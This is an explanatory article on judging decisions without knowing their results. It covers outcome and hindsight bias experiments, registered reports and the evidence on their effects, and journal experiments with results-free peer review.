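# Outcome-Blind Evaluation: Judging Decisions Without Knowing Their Results

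## What does it mean to judge a decision without knowing its outcome?

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision without knowing how it turned out. The result may be hidden from the judge, or it may not exist yet. The judge rates the reasoning behind the decision and the information the decision maker had. Some scientific journals review studies this way, and some hospitals do the same with patient care. Chess and sports analysts do something similar by calculation, and researchers have begun to ask whether language models can do the judging.

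A decision, here, is a commitment to one option while others are open. According to Princeton University's *What is a decision?*, the decision scientist Ron Howard used the phrase "an irrevocable allocation of resources" in 1966 to distinguish a commitment from a mere plan. The outcome is what happens afterwards, partly because of the decision and partly because of things nobody controlled. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, by the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988), sorts the relevant information into what only the decision maker knew at the time, what the decision maker and the judge both know, and what only the judge knows, later on. The outcome belongs to the last group, so a judge who relies on it is evaluating the decision with information the decision maker didn't have.

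Suppose a doctor can treat an illness in two ways. One treatment has a 90% survival rate and the other 80%, and they are alike in everything else the patient cares about. The doctor knows both figures and picks the 90% treatment, but the patient dies.

A judge who doesn't know that the patient died would conclude that the decision was right, because the doctor chose the treatment with the higher chance of survival. A judge who knows of the death should reach the same verdict, because the doctor's figures already included the risk of death. About ten of every 100 patients who get the better treatment die, and nobody can tell beforehand which ten. It may be true that this patient would probably have lived on the other treatment (the chance is 80% if the two treatments fail independently of each other). That is no criticism of the doctor, because before treatment began the patient had a higher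 chance of surviving on the chosen treatment, about 90%.

Judging decisions by their results can also make bad decisions look good. A colleague who gives 100 such patients the treatment with an 80% survival rate, instead of the one with a 90% rate, makes the wrong choice every time, yet about 80 of them survive. If we compare one random patient from each doctor, only the better doctor's patient survives 18% of the time, and only the worse doctor's patient survives 8% of the time. In the other 74% of cases, both patients survive or both die, so the results don't show which doctor chose better.

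### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means rating the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out, when the result adds no information the judge needs. If the judge doesn't know what a doctor knew, a patient's death can be fair evidence that the doctor chose carelessly. Baron and Hershey therefore gave judges the relevant information the decision maker had, so that the outcome added nothing useful.

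In the first of their five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would also be reasonable, and 0 meant that the two options were equally good. One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decided to operate. The students gave that decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

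Later experiments ruled out some other explanations for the bias. Students might have taken a death as a sign of poor surgical skill, so in one experiment they read that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation and knew nothing they did not. The bias remained. It also appeared in money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where even results that never happened affected students' judgments. They thought less of a person who took the safe option if the gamble would have paid off. Most of the students did not think they should judge decisions this way. Baron and Hershey suggest several causes, including a rule of thumb that bad results come from bad decisions, which is useful in ordinary life but which people also use in cases where it does not apply.

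Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw the same case with both endings, so many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, a wider gap than in the original. Most participants thought that the outcome *should* count, and only 44 said it should not. Those 44 also showed the bias, but it is hard to call the effect a mistake for the majority, who seem to have had a different idea of what makes a decision good.

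Neither study had a group that rated the decision without being given an ending, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues added such a rating, which is a small-scale outcome-blind evaluation, and used it as the baseline for measuring the shift.

### Hindsight bias

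Hindsight bias is the belief, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a physician whose patient sues over a missed tumour. A second physician, holding a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it on the earlier one. Using the later X-ray to treat the patient is ordinary learning, but it is an error to judge the earlier reading by it. The law of many countries forbids this error by allowing courts to hold defendants only to what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

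The two biases are easy to confuse because both make a decision look worse after a bad outcome. When the doctor's patient dies after the 90% treatment, a judge with hindsight bias faults the doctor because he thinks the death was foreseeable and the real risk must have been well above 10%. A judge with outcome bias accepts the 10% and still rates the doctor lower. Baron and Hershey could isolate this direct effect on the verdict because they stated the odds. In real cases nobody states them, and both biases can operate at once.

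The classic measurement comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Some were first told that one of the four had really happened, which for most of them was false. On average, an ending seemed 10.8 percentage points more likely to people who believed it had occurred. An error of that size would be enough to reverse a close verdict like the one on the doctor. Add 10.8 points to a 10% risk of death, and the better treatment looks slightly worse than the one with a 20% risk. This is only an illustration, since the students were reading vignettes and not weighing treatments.

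The size of the effect in this kind of experiment remains unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. Both failures paired the replication with a study of depressive symptoms, and the atlas quotes them in nearly the same words, so they may be a single project listed twice. Even so, outcome bias supports the case for hiding results better than Fischhoff's design does.

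Telling judges to ignore a result would be easier than hiding it. Fischhoff told students who had read an ending to answer as if they had not, but they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who had never seen it. This was not reliably better than giving no instruction. Later results are more encouraging. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the ending first gave it an average probability of 58.85%, then lowered that to 49.22% when asked for the view from before the event. Roese and Vohs also find good support for asking judges to explain how things could have turned out differently, although in the study of physicians they describe, this reduced the bias without removing it. People can therefore correct themselves to some degree, but an instruction to ignore the result still depends on the judge agreeing that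 it is irrelevant, and most participants in the bypass replication did not agree.

### Four designs

Four quite different procedures go by the name of blinding or do its work. They differ in what stays hidden, from whom, and when.

| Design | What stays hidden | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before the result exists | The result | Everyone | Until the result comes in |
| Removing a known result | The result | The judge only | After the event, until the judge has given a rating |
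| Hiding the treatment | The decision, meaning which treatment the patient got | The person who measures the result | While that person measures |
| Calculating an expected value | Nothing; the formula has no place for the actual result | No one | At any time |

Judging before the result exists is the cleanest of these methods, because nobody can reveal the result to the judge. Journals do this when they review a study's plan before the data are in. A reviewer who rates the plan then has no hindsight to correct, but the researcher goes on to see the results, and having written the plan down early may not reduce the researcher's hindsight bias. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Those who had preregistered (recorded their plan before seeing results) found their results neither more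 nor less expected than the others did, with a correlation of −0.01.

If the outcome is already known, someone has to remove it from the material before the evaluator sees it. A hospital can omit a patient's death from the record it gives to another doctor for review, and a journal can send reviewers a finished paper without its results. Other people know the outcome, and the edited material may still contain traces of it.

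A blinded clinical trial hides the treatment, whereas the other two designs hide the result. The person who examines the patients has to see the result to record it, but must not know which treatment each patient received, because an examiner who expects the new drug to work may see improvement that is not there. The other two designs guard against the opposite error, in which knowing the result colours the judge's view of the decision. The examiner in a trial does not judge anyone's decision, but in medicine, figures like the doctor's 90% and 80% come from trials, and a blind review that relies on bad figures will be wrong however well it hides what happened to the patient.

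Expected value, the average of a choice's possible results weighted by their probabilities, doesn't depend on a human verdict. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the doctor's choice is worth 0.9 and the alternative 0.8, whatever happens to the patient. Poker players think this way, and they have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging a play by whether it won. The correct play depends on the stakes as well as the chance of winning. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers, oversimplifies by describing the correct play in poker as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. Paying $10 for a one-in-four chance at $60 gains $5 on average, even though the player loses three hands out of four.

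### Two tests

Any such procedure has to pass two tests. In the designs that hide the result, the judge must not be able to infer it. And the blind rating must still track the quality of the decision. (For a trial assessor both tests turn round: the assessor must not be able to infer the treatment, and the measurement must still track the patient's condition. A formula cannot guess, so for expected value the second test carries all the weight.)

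A case file leaks the outcome if judges can use it to distinguish patients who survived from those who died, among patients whose odds were the same when the doctor chose the treatment. The clue might be notes that stop abruptly on the third day or a letter from the family's lawyer. Guessing the outcome correctly more than half the time isn't enough to show a leak, because good decisions tend to turn out well. If judges read that the doctor chose a treatment with a 90% chance of survival, they can guess every time that the patient survived and be right nine times in ten without any leak.

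A record edited to hide the outcome must still let judges tell good decisions from bad ones. If one option offered a 90% chance of survival and another offered 80%, blind judges should rate the first choice higher, but they can't if the editing removed the survival figures along with any mention of a death. Adaptivity, the readiness to change course when new information arrives, is harder to preserve. The National Academies count it among the marks of a good decision, but the evidence for it is what the decision maker did next, and that part of the record often reveals the outcome.

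The last experiment by Baron and Hershey is a model for checking the second point, because in part of it the better decision had the worse result. Students imagined a partner who drew cards for them both, with red cards winning. The partner drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. The switch was sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because the unknown deck then seemed to offer a better than even chance of red. The students became more willing to let the partner choose for them after the wins and less willing after the losses, which is the wrong way round. Hiding the colours would not have fixed this, because the partner knew the first card's colour when deciding to switch. A fair file would have to show the first card and conceal the second, and the judge would still have to notice what the first card implied,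 which only a few of the students mentioned.

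## How do registered reports work, and what have they changed?

Hiding a study's results from reviewers is awkward once somebody knows them. Scientific journals can avoid this difficulty with a format called the registered report. Before the authors know the results, reviewers assess the research question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish the study.

Registered reports are a response to publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results (those that support the hypothesis) to be published more often than other studies. If twenty teams each test a useless memory pill at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, one of them, on average, will get a positive result by luck. A journal that prefers exciting findings publishes that study and rejects the other nineteen, and its readers conclude that the pill works. Authors add to the problem. Some don't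 submit a failed study because they expect a rejection. Others try different analyses until something is significant (p-hacking), or rewrite the hypothesis so that it seems to have predicted the results, which psychologists call HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known.

### The two stages

Suppose a team wants to know whether an afternoon nap helps students remember a list of words. The team writes the introduction and methods of its paper, including the hypothesis (nappers will recall more words), the number of students, the rules for excluding anyone and the exact statistical test. It then sends these sections to a journal for Stage 1 review.

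Stage 1 reviewers may object to anything in the plan. They can recommend rejection because the question is trivial, because the hypothesis doesn't follow from the theory, or because the experiment couldn't settle the question whatever the result. They can also ask for changes while the team can still make them. If the team plans to test 60 students, half of them nappers, a reviewer can point out that the study would miss a real benefit of 0.4 standard deviations about two times in three. With 200 students, it would miss that benefit only one time in five. In ordinary peer review, a reviewer can make the same complaint only after the experiment is over, when the authors can do little except admit that the sample was small.

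If the plan passes, usually after revision, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the approved plan and draw conclusions that the evidence supports. The authors normally deposit the plan in a registry, openly or under a temporary embargo, and then run the study.

At Stage 2, the authors submit the whole paper, with the approved plan, the results and a discussion. The reviewers, who may be the same people or new ones, check whether the authors kept to the plan, whether any extra analyses are sound, and whether the data support the conclusions. The *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a template that any journal can adapt, rule out decisions based on how important, novel or clear the results seem.

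So if the nap makes no difference, the journal can't reject the paper for that. A reviewer who accepted a 30-minute nap at Stage 1 also can't now argue that it should have lasted 90 minutes. Even if the reviewer is right, the time to object was before the result came in. The journal can still reject the paper if the team dropped 15 students without saying so, or claims that naps are useless for everyone after testing only undergraduates. It can also reject a study that fails a quality check in the approved plan, such as showing that the memory test detects some difference already known to exist. Passing such a check must not depend on whether the nap makes a difference, or the result would again influence the journal's decision.

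The authors can run analyses that are not in the plan. If naps seem to help only the students who slept badly the night before, the authors can report this but must label it exploratory, because the idea came from looking at the data.

Stage 2 is not blind, because the reviewers know the results. They are told to disregard them, and Fischhoff's students were poor at following that kind of instruction. The journal protects the authors by settling, before Stage 2, the questions a disappointed reviewer would want to dispute, and the editor can overrule anyone who reopens them.

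### What preregistration leaves out

Preregistration alone involves much less than a registered report. Researchers record a dated plan in a registry. Nobody reviews the plan, so a registry will accept the version with 60 students as readily as the version with 200. No journal has promised to publish the study either, so when the nap team submits its finished paper, the editor can see that the nap had no effect and reject the paper for that reason.

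Preregistration and registered reports both make p-hacking and HARKing easier to catch, provided that somebody compares the plan with the paper. Only a registered report also prevents the journal from rejecting the paper because of its results. Studies that lump the two practices together therefore can't show which part of the procedure is responsible for any effect they find.

### From parapsychology to *Nature*

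In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested that journals should evaluate research by its procedures alone, so that referees could not call a sound study inconclusive because of its results. The first journal to try something like this was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced an early form of registered report. By 1976 the journal was reviewing studies of telepathy and similar claims in advance. It ran these reports alongside ordinary articles for 17 years, until it dropped them in 1992, but mainstream scientists hardly noticed.

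Medicine adopted registration instead. A 1997 US law required researchers to register certain clinical trials, the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 a committee of leading medical editors had made registration a condition of publication. This made it harder to hide a trial with unwelcome results, but no medical journal promised to publish a registered trial regardless of its outcome.

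The modern format dates from 2012, when editors at *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* independently proposed it. Both journals began offering it in 2013. Chambers (2019), the neuroscientist who introduced it at *Cortex*, counted more than 200 journals that accepted registered reports, and the 30 or so early adopters had together published about 200 of them. Two years later, over 300 journals offered the format, but around two-thirds had not yet published a completed registered report. The other 94 had published 591 in total.

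In June 2026 *Nature* opened registered reports to every discipline it covers, having previously limited them to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, according to the publisher's press release, *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026). The journal had already published its first completed registered report, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*. Authors can also get a plan reviewed without choosing a journal first. Peer Community in Registered Reports (PCI RR) reviews both stages, and 35 journals have agreed to accept eligible papers it recommends without reviewing them again.

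Outside psychology and neuroscience, many researchers have yet to adopt even preregistration, which is simpler than a registered report. Abreu (2026), in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, describes its uptake in the life sciences as low.

### Fewer hypotheses survive

If journals accept registered reports without seeing the results, these reports should support their hypotheses less often than other articles do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) tested this in psychology by comparing 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". Of the ordinary articles, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

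A different count, covering 296 hypotheses in 127 registered reports from several fields, gave a similar result, with about 60% null results.

The gap looks smaller in sport and exercise science. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, screened 4,693 records from two databases and found only ten registered reports that stated a hypothesis. They matched these with 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. For first hypotheses, the measure used in psychology, the support rates were 70% in registered reports and 86% in ordinary articles (p = .095). For all hypotheses, the rates were 54% and 79% (p < .001).

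Both results are less clear than they look. The 70% figure represents seven of ten articles, so one study coming out differently would have changed it to 60% or 80%. The reported p-value of .095 also matches a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same counts (7 of 10 against 51 of 59) gives roughly .19. The comparison over all hypotheses has larger numbers, 41 against 162, but the 41 came from the same ten articles. Hypotheses that share a sample and a method tend to have similar outcomes, so these provide less information than 41 separate studies would. The difference is in the same direction as the psychology result, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

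Preregistering a study without the journal's promise to publish it does not seem to lower the share of positive results. Researchers compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 related studies from the same year that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and 55% of them based the sample size on a power analysis (a calculation of how likely the study is to detect a real effect), against 23% of the others.

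Subtracting one finding from the other doesn't show that the journal's promise accounts for the whole drop, because the researchers counted hypotheses differently in preregistered studies and in the others. For the preregistered studies, they counted the hypotheses in the plan. The others had no plan, so the researchers counted every test in the results section that wasn't a routine check or labelled as exploratory. Including minor tests could have lowered the success rate for ordinary articles to 68%, when the first hypothesis in such articles succeeds 96% of the time by Scheel's measure. If publication bias mostly affects an article's central claim, this method would tend to miss it.

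### Authors who depart from the plan

Registering a plan limits authors' choices only if they follow it. Peter Clayson, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, led a search for preregistered studies and registered reports that used electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. EEG researchers make many choices in turning the raw signal into a result, so they have plenty of room to adjust an analysis. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Clayson's team found 385 such studies, 92 of which had led to published papers. They compared each paper with its plan on eight points, including the hypothesis, sample size, exclusions and statistics. Only 15 papers followed the plan in full, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the authors had registered.

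Clayson doesn't suspect fraud, and thinks busy researchers just don't bother to report small changes. Some of the deviations may be harmless, and a deviation is much less of a problem when it is disclosed. Clayson's own study was a registered report, and the paper lists where the team departed from its plan, as registered reports are supposed to do.

The overall figure of 15 in 92 can't show whether Stage 2 review works, because the sample mixes registered reports with plain preregistrations. Stage 2 reviewers are supposed to compare a registered report with its plan, but perhaps nobody did this for the preregistrations. Outsiders could check for themselves if the approved plans were public. In 2018, only half of the 70 journals with a permanent registered-report policy required plans to be made public, but a later survey of 213 journals found that 87% did.

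### Are the studies better?

The registered report format could produce honest null results from dull or badly designed studies. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues therefore asked 353 researchers to review 29 published registered reports and 57 comparison articles. About half of the comparison articles were by the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics from the same journals. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes their method, which was partly outcome-blind. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind. They rated each paper on eight criteria after reading only the introduction and proposed method, on seven more after reading the results, and on the last four after reading the title and abstract.

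Registered reports got the higher average rating on all 19 criteria. Their advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods, the rigour of the analysis and the overall quality of the paper. It was slight for novelty, and the uncertainty was wide enough that ordinary articles could be a little ahead. Still, the published registered reports don't look noticeably less original, which answers a common worry that reviewers who can't see the results will approve safe and boring work. Reviewers may sometimes do so.

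Other studies offer some support. Researchers reran the analyses of 35 psychology registered reports with open data and code, and reproduced the published results in 57% of cases, compared with 31% in an earlier attempt with ordinary articles. Researchers on 16 funded projects in the psychology of religion said that reviewers' comments before data collection had improved their methods and statistics. This is weak evidence, because researchers who are guaranteed publication have reason to be pleased with their reviewers.

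Soderberg's result bears on whether blind ratings track the quality of what they rate, but it doesn't test the Stage 1 reviewers, because all 29 registered reports had passed Stage 1. Without rejected plans for comparison, we can't tell whether reviewers pick the better plans or only improve the ones they get. Either would be valuable, but if the benefit comes from improving the plans, it is due to early criticism rather than blindness. A journal could in principle offer early criticism and still choose papers by their results.

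### What else could explain the gap

In all of these comparisons, authors chose the format rather than being assigned one at random, and they may have chosen for reasons that also affect the results.

Some arithmetic helps here. The share of positive results in an unselected set of studies depends on how many of the hypotheses are true, and on statistical power, meaning the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there:

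share positive = (share true × power) + (share false × 5%)

The 5% is the share of false hypotheses that get a positive result by chance. With a good power of 90%, the share of positive results can't exceed 90% even if every hypothesis is true. Without selection or p-hacking, psychologists could reach the 96% that Scheel found in ordinary articles only if nearly all their hypotheses were true and their power was at least 96%. The 96% is a little inflated because it counts partly supported hypotheses as positive, but even allowing for that, this is implausible. So the ordinary literature looks biased, whatever one thinks of registered reports.

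The 44% is harder to interpret. It would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true if the studies had 90% power, and about 71% if they had 60% power. Either is possible. We also don't know how often the hypotheses in ordinary articles are true, so we can't say how much of the 52-point gap is bias. Suppose that 80% of them are true and that the studies have 80% power. Honest reporting would then give 65% positive results, so 31 of the 52 points would come from bias and the other 21 from differences in what the two groups of researchers set out to test. Those inputs are invented, and other reasonable ones would split the gap differently.

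Such differences are likely because guaranteed publication is most valuable to a researcher who expects that the experiment might fail. Researchers therefore have a motive to submit risky hypotheses as registered reports, but to test near-certain ones right away and write them up in the ordinary way. This would lower the rate of positive results in registered reports even if editors had never been biased.

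Replications, which repeat an earlier study to see whether its result holds up, could have the same effect. They suit the format because the method already exists and a null result is informative. The format's early promoters also wanted more of them. *Registered Reports*, a 2014 editorial introducing the approach, argued that journals discourage replications by undervaluing them. But replications can't easily account for the whole gap. If the original studies among the registered reports succeeded 96% of the time, like ordinary articles, and the replications 40% of the time, then 93% of the 71 registered reports would have to be replications to bring the average down to 44%. Even if every replication failed, 54% of the reports would have to be replications.

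Greater statistical power is unlikely to explain the lower rate of positive results in registered reports. Journals often require large samples for these studies, which should have raised the rate, because larger samples make it easier to detect effects that exist. Greater power may well explain part of the higher ratings for rigour. But Stage 1 reviewers often request the larger sample, and in those cases the added power is part of how the format improves rigour, not a rival explanation.

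Registered reports may also attract careful, open-minded people who would probably report null results and design decent experiments in any format. Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, raise this objection to a comparison of animal experiments in which 22 preregistered papers scored 0.79 for reporting quality, compared with 0.64 for 13 papers matched by author and 0.59 for 20 matched by journal. They argue that teams that volunteer to preregister may already have better habits, and that matching by author doesn't remove the problem, since authors can improve over time for other reasons.

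The same reply applies to Soderberg's design, though less strongly than to Scheel's, which did not match on authors. Comparing two papers by the same lead author removes stable differences between people, but the author may have saved the most careful project for the registered report. Soderberg called the matching the strongest strategy available short of a randomized trial, which seems fair.

A journal that commits to publishing a study before the data exist can't select among accepted studies by their results, as long as it keeps its promise. This follows from the procedure and needs no experiment to confirm it. Researchers are still uncertain how much the promise changes the literature as a whole, whether it changes how authors behave, and whether the studies would have been just as good without it. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026),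 a review of research on the format within psychology, found only limited evidence and called for more research, particularly on how authors and reviewers produce and judge these papers.

### What happened to the randomized trial

In *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed a randomized trial of registered reports. Nosek's organisation, the Center for Open Science, is a nonprofit that has promoted the format for years and also ran the Soderberg study, so they deserve credit for proposing a trial that could embarrass it. The US National Science Foundation agreed to fund the trial, and the grant record in HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* shows $750,000 for work with journals over four years, ending in August 2026.

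The trial has no published result and seems never to have started. In September 2026, Haber explained in *What is in the Registered Revisions Meta Trial Development and Pilot Report?* that the centre's initial attempt at a single trial did not launch because the incentives for journals were wrong, one design was too inflexible for all of them, and coordinating them was too hard.

The centre has used the same grant for two other experiments. One concerns a policy called Registered Revisions, which starts later in the process than a registered report does. Authors submit a finished paper, including results. If the reviewers ask for new data or a new analysis, the authors write a plan for it, and the editor can accept the paper based on that plan, before anyone knows the new results. *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review*, the article that introduced the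 policy, presents it as a way for authors and editors to try precommitment without adopting the full two-stage process.

Each participating journal runs its own small trial, and the centre pools the data. In the pilot, seven journals had randomized 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, and five of those had received a final decision, according to the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. The main outcome is the time from submission to decision, and the centre also records how often authors report null results. Even a large, successful trial would not answer the original question, because the editor has already seen the main results when the policy takes effect and judges only the additional work blind.

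The other experiment comes much closer. Researchers who want early access to the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries, must first submit either a preregistration or a registered report. In the trial described in the Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*, volunteers are randomly assigned to write one or the other. Both groups write down a plan and work with the same data, so the comparison could isolate what journal review and the promise to publish add to a plan. Random assignment also removes self-selection, at least among people willing to take part.

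The experiment has its own weaknesses. Participants assigned to a registered report may give up and go back to preregistration, and if many do, the two groups will look alike whatever the format's merits. All the participants are analysing an existing survey, so reviewers can't improve the data collection, which may be where Stage 1 criticism helps most. The centre began recruiting in 2023 and had published no results by early December 2026.

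Other researchers have considered running a randomized trial at the point of funding, where a funder and a journal review the same plan and award funding and in-principle acceptance together. They judged such a trial feasible in principle, but the existing partnerships receive too few submissions for one.

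## What happens when journals hide results that already exist?

Researchers must submit a registered report before they have results, but most papers reach a journal after the study is finished and written up. The editor can still remove the results and discussion and ask reviewers to judge the rest, a procedure known as results-free review. This is only useful if results sway reviewers, which several teams have tested by showing reviewers the same study with different results.

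### One study, two endings

Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, and his colleagues wrote two versions of a manuscript about a made-up clinical trial. Every patient in the trial received antibiotics before a joint replacement or spine operation, and half also received them for 24 hours afterwards. In one version one of the two treatments worked better, while in the other neither clearly did. The versions were otherwise identical, including five errors that the team had planted. In 2008 and 2009 the team submitted the manuscript to two orthopaedic journals, whose reviewers knew that they might receive a test paper at some point but not which paper it was. Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review.

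Among reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the other version. Reviewers of the positive version also found fewer of the planted errors, an average of 0.41 against 0.85. They scored the methods section higher, 8.24 against 7.53, even though it was word for word the same in both versions.

A reviewer could defend the difference in recommendations by arguing that surgeons learn more from a treatment that works than from a finding of no difference, although Leopold had picked a question on which either answer should affect patient care. That argument can't justify the difference in methods scores, which is outcome bias in the strict sense. The error counts are harder to interpret. A positive result may have made reviewers less careful, or a null result may have made them look for what had gone wrong. Nobody read the paper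 without any results, so we can't tell which. Even the group that found more errors missed over four of the five on average.

The bias also varied between the two journals. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version for publication and 71% recommended the other version, according to Science News' *Journal bias*, which covered an early presentation of the study. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

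Psychologists have found a weaker effect. In an experiment described in *Metascience on Peer Review*, Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz added a fake abstract to the real submissions for a psychology conference they organised in 2015. Some of the 127 reviewers saw a version with a statistically significant result, and the others saw one without. The significant version scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale (p = .039), according to *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* by Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who was the conference's keynote speaker. Elson's team doubted that a bias of this size would have changed many acceptance decisions there. Other reviewers might show more bias or less. The organisers supported open science, and their reviewers may have been unusually fair to null results. On the other hand, the abstracts were at most 300 words long, so reviewers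 had little to judge except the result.

The largest of these experiments asked economists for their opinions, not for real reviews. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) invited 14,087 researchers at leading economics departments to take part, and 480 (3.4%) did. Each read four short descriptions of studies. One was about giving $8,000 to students from low-income families to see whether more of them would finish a degree. Some economists read that the money raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that it did so by 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both versions, so the estimates were equally precise. The true effect plausibly lies between about 1 and 12 points in the first version, and between about −5 and 7 in the second.

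The economists estimated that a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, at about 43% rather than 57%. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower and its importance 0.33 standard deviations lower. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did, though only about 35 people in the sample (7.2%) were editors.

One possible defence of the penalty is that journals should favour surprising results, because those change more minds. Economists have built formal models of when this is the right policy. If journals reward surprise, a null result should look more publishable when experts expected a large effect. Chopra's team tested this by telling some participants what experts had predicted, and the penalty instead grew by 6.3 points when experts expected a large effect. In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career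 researchers rated null results as much less precise than significant ones, by 1.27 standard deviations, even though the standard errors were identical, so at least part of the penalty looks like a statistical mistake.

The publication figures reflect what economists believe journals do, but journals' own records give less support for that belief. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) examined manuscripts submitted to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where Leopold's team found its larger effect, and found that the journal had accepted positive and other studies at similar rates. *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, a study of submitted medical trials, estimated that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results after adjusting for quality. The uncertainty range was 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with no bias and with a large one.

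These records are compatible with the experiments. Editors may overrule reviewers who are unfair to a null result. Authors may also submit null results only from very strong studies. Equal acceptance rates would then mean that reviewers were treating better papers no better than the rest. Okike's team suspected that null results were scarce in orthopaedics mainly because researchers didn't submit them. If so, hiding results from reviewers would help only by persuading researchers to submit more of them.

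### A special issue without results

None of these experiments included reviewers who saw no result, but some journals have tried this. In *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) describe a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* that they guest-edited. They invited detailed plans for studies that nobody had yet carried out, and finished papers with every mention of the results removed. Anyone submitting a finished paper had to show that a curious reviewer could not find the results elsewhere.

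The guest editors received 19 submissions, nine of them plans for research that had not begun. They rejected eight of the 19 without review, in some cases because the paper gave too little detail or discussed research transparency but contained no original research. One author withdrew. Reviewers read the other ten, and the journal accepted three after revision.

None of the three teams knew their results during the review. Two collected their data only after the journal had accepted the design. The third, which studied the courts that audit Brazilian politicians, had its data but had not analysed them. Political scientists discussing results-free review often think of the pilot first, yet it published no paper whose authors knew the results while reviewers did not. The three papers it did publish are closer to registered reports.

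When asked to review papers without results, 37% of reviewers declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%, and the journal's permanent editors agreed that the reviews were better than average. The guest editors had feared that reviewers would refuse the work or do it carelessly. Reviewers wrote less about the interpretation of statistics and more about whether the theory made sense and whether the design could test it. For every submission involving fieldwork, they asked whether the authors understood the country they were studying. Several noticed when authors had listed so many hypotheses that one was bound to succeed. We can't be sure that hiding the results caused any of this, because nobody reviewed the same papers in the ordinary way, and the people judging the reviews had organised the pilot.

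Matt Winters, a reviewer for the pilot, told the political science blog The Monkey Cage that he found papers more pleasant to read when the authors had results to promote, and that without results he had to think harder about what made a question worth asking. But he did not think reviewers would find the task strange, since academics already judge grant applications and thesis proposals without knowing how the research will turn out.

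Reviewers had much more trouble with null results. With the actual finding hidden, they imagined that the study had found nothing and asked themselves whether they would still want to read it. The answer was no for many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones. Sometimes they found the theory implausible. If nobody believes that sunspots cause protests, readers learn little from a study showing that they don't. In other cases, a simpler theory already explained the facts, or the experiment was so far removed from the theory that a null result would only show that the test was poor.

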